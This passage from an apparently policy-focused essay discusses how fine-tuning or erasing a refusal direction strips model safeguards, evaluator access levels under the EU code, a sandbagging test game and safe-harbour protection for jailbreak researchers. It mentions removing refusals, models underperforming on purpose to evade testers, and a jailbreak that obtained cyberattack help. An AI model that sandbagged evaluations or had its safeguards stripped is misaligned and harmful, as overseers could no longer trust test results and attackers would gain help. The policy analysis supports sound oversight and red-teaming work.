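But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and erasing a refusal direction needs no training. Someone who does either to an open-weight model and publishes the result stays far below the Commission's threshold. A rule based on behaviour would catch such cases, for example by covering any altered model that fails safety tests the original passed. But every small business that modifies a model would then have to run those tests, and regulators would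 have to agree on which ones count. The Commission's rule is much easier to apply, but it does not deal with stripped safeguards.

### What outside evaluators get

Independent evaluators could have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, where much of the published evidence came from Anthropic. Providers already let some outsiders test new models, but set the terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can usually send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought. They often can't verify the limited information they get, and they have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

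The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access and matched them to phrases in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
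| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A model with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The code calls the lowest level "best practice", which is an odd name for it. Evaluators' ability to fine-tune the model probably matters most, and the proposal's definitions list fine-tuning under white-box access. In the sandbagging game, the testers were nearly helpless until they could train the models.

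The proposal sensibly treats time and information separately from access to the model, since an evaluator with the weights and four days may find less than one with an ordinary interface and a month. Charnock and colleagues consider periods from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Longer access also lets evaluators rerun their tests, which can correct results that made a model look more dangerous or safer than it is.

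Providers have real security reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns how to defeat those classifiers, and attackers would benefit if that knowledge leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal a model's width, and people who test several companies' models might unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time shortly before a release, when a provider probably has the least to spare.

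Charnock and colleagues think other industries have already solved most of these problems. A provider can give evaluators accounts that expire, record what they open, or have them read sensitive documents in a secure room. It can also use structured access to avoid sharing the weights. But some of the more advanced tools aren't ready. Secure enclaves, which let two parties compute on data without revealing it to each other, still require everyone to be online at once.

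These measures seem adequate for a handful of vetted organisations, which is all the proposal requires. Anthropic's promises after the suspension partly meet the proposal, since they include early access to both models and safeguards. But Anthropic promised this access to government partners, so it is unclear what a university or a nonprofit would get.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Many jailbreaks come from people with an ordinary account and no special agreement with the provider. Trying to break the safeguards usually violates the terms of use, so a researcher who does it to report a fault risks losing her account or, in principle, being sued. The provider's logs may look the same whether she means to report the fault or exploit it.

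In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that providers make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The legal commitment is not to sue them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for the research. Longpre and colleagues argued that providers' own access programmes are no substitute, because they represent too few kinds of researcher and let the company choose who examines it.

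A provider can object that criminals will also call themselves researchers. Closing accounts is one of the few controls that works against an attacker who keeps trying, and a provider would lose it by promising not to close the account of anyone who claimed good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed letting independent bodies such as universities help choose who gets protection, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. That deals with most of the objection, but it excludes some skilled amateurs who have no institution to vouch for them. The legal promise carries less risk, since a provider could still close a suspicious account at once and sue anyone who had used a jailbreak to do harm.

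Providers have made some progress since then. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argued in August 2026 that outside researchers still lacked effective ways to report what they found. One of its authors researches universal jailbreaks, so the authors have a stake in better treatment for testers, but a good example supports their argument. Someone had recently got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood FAR.AI's search.
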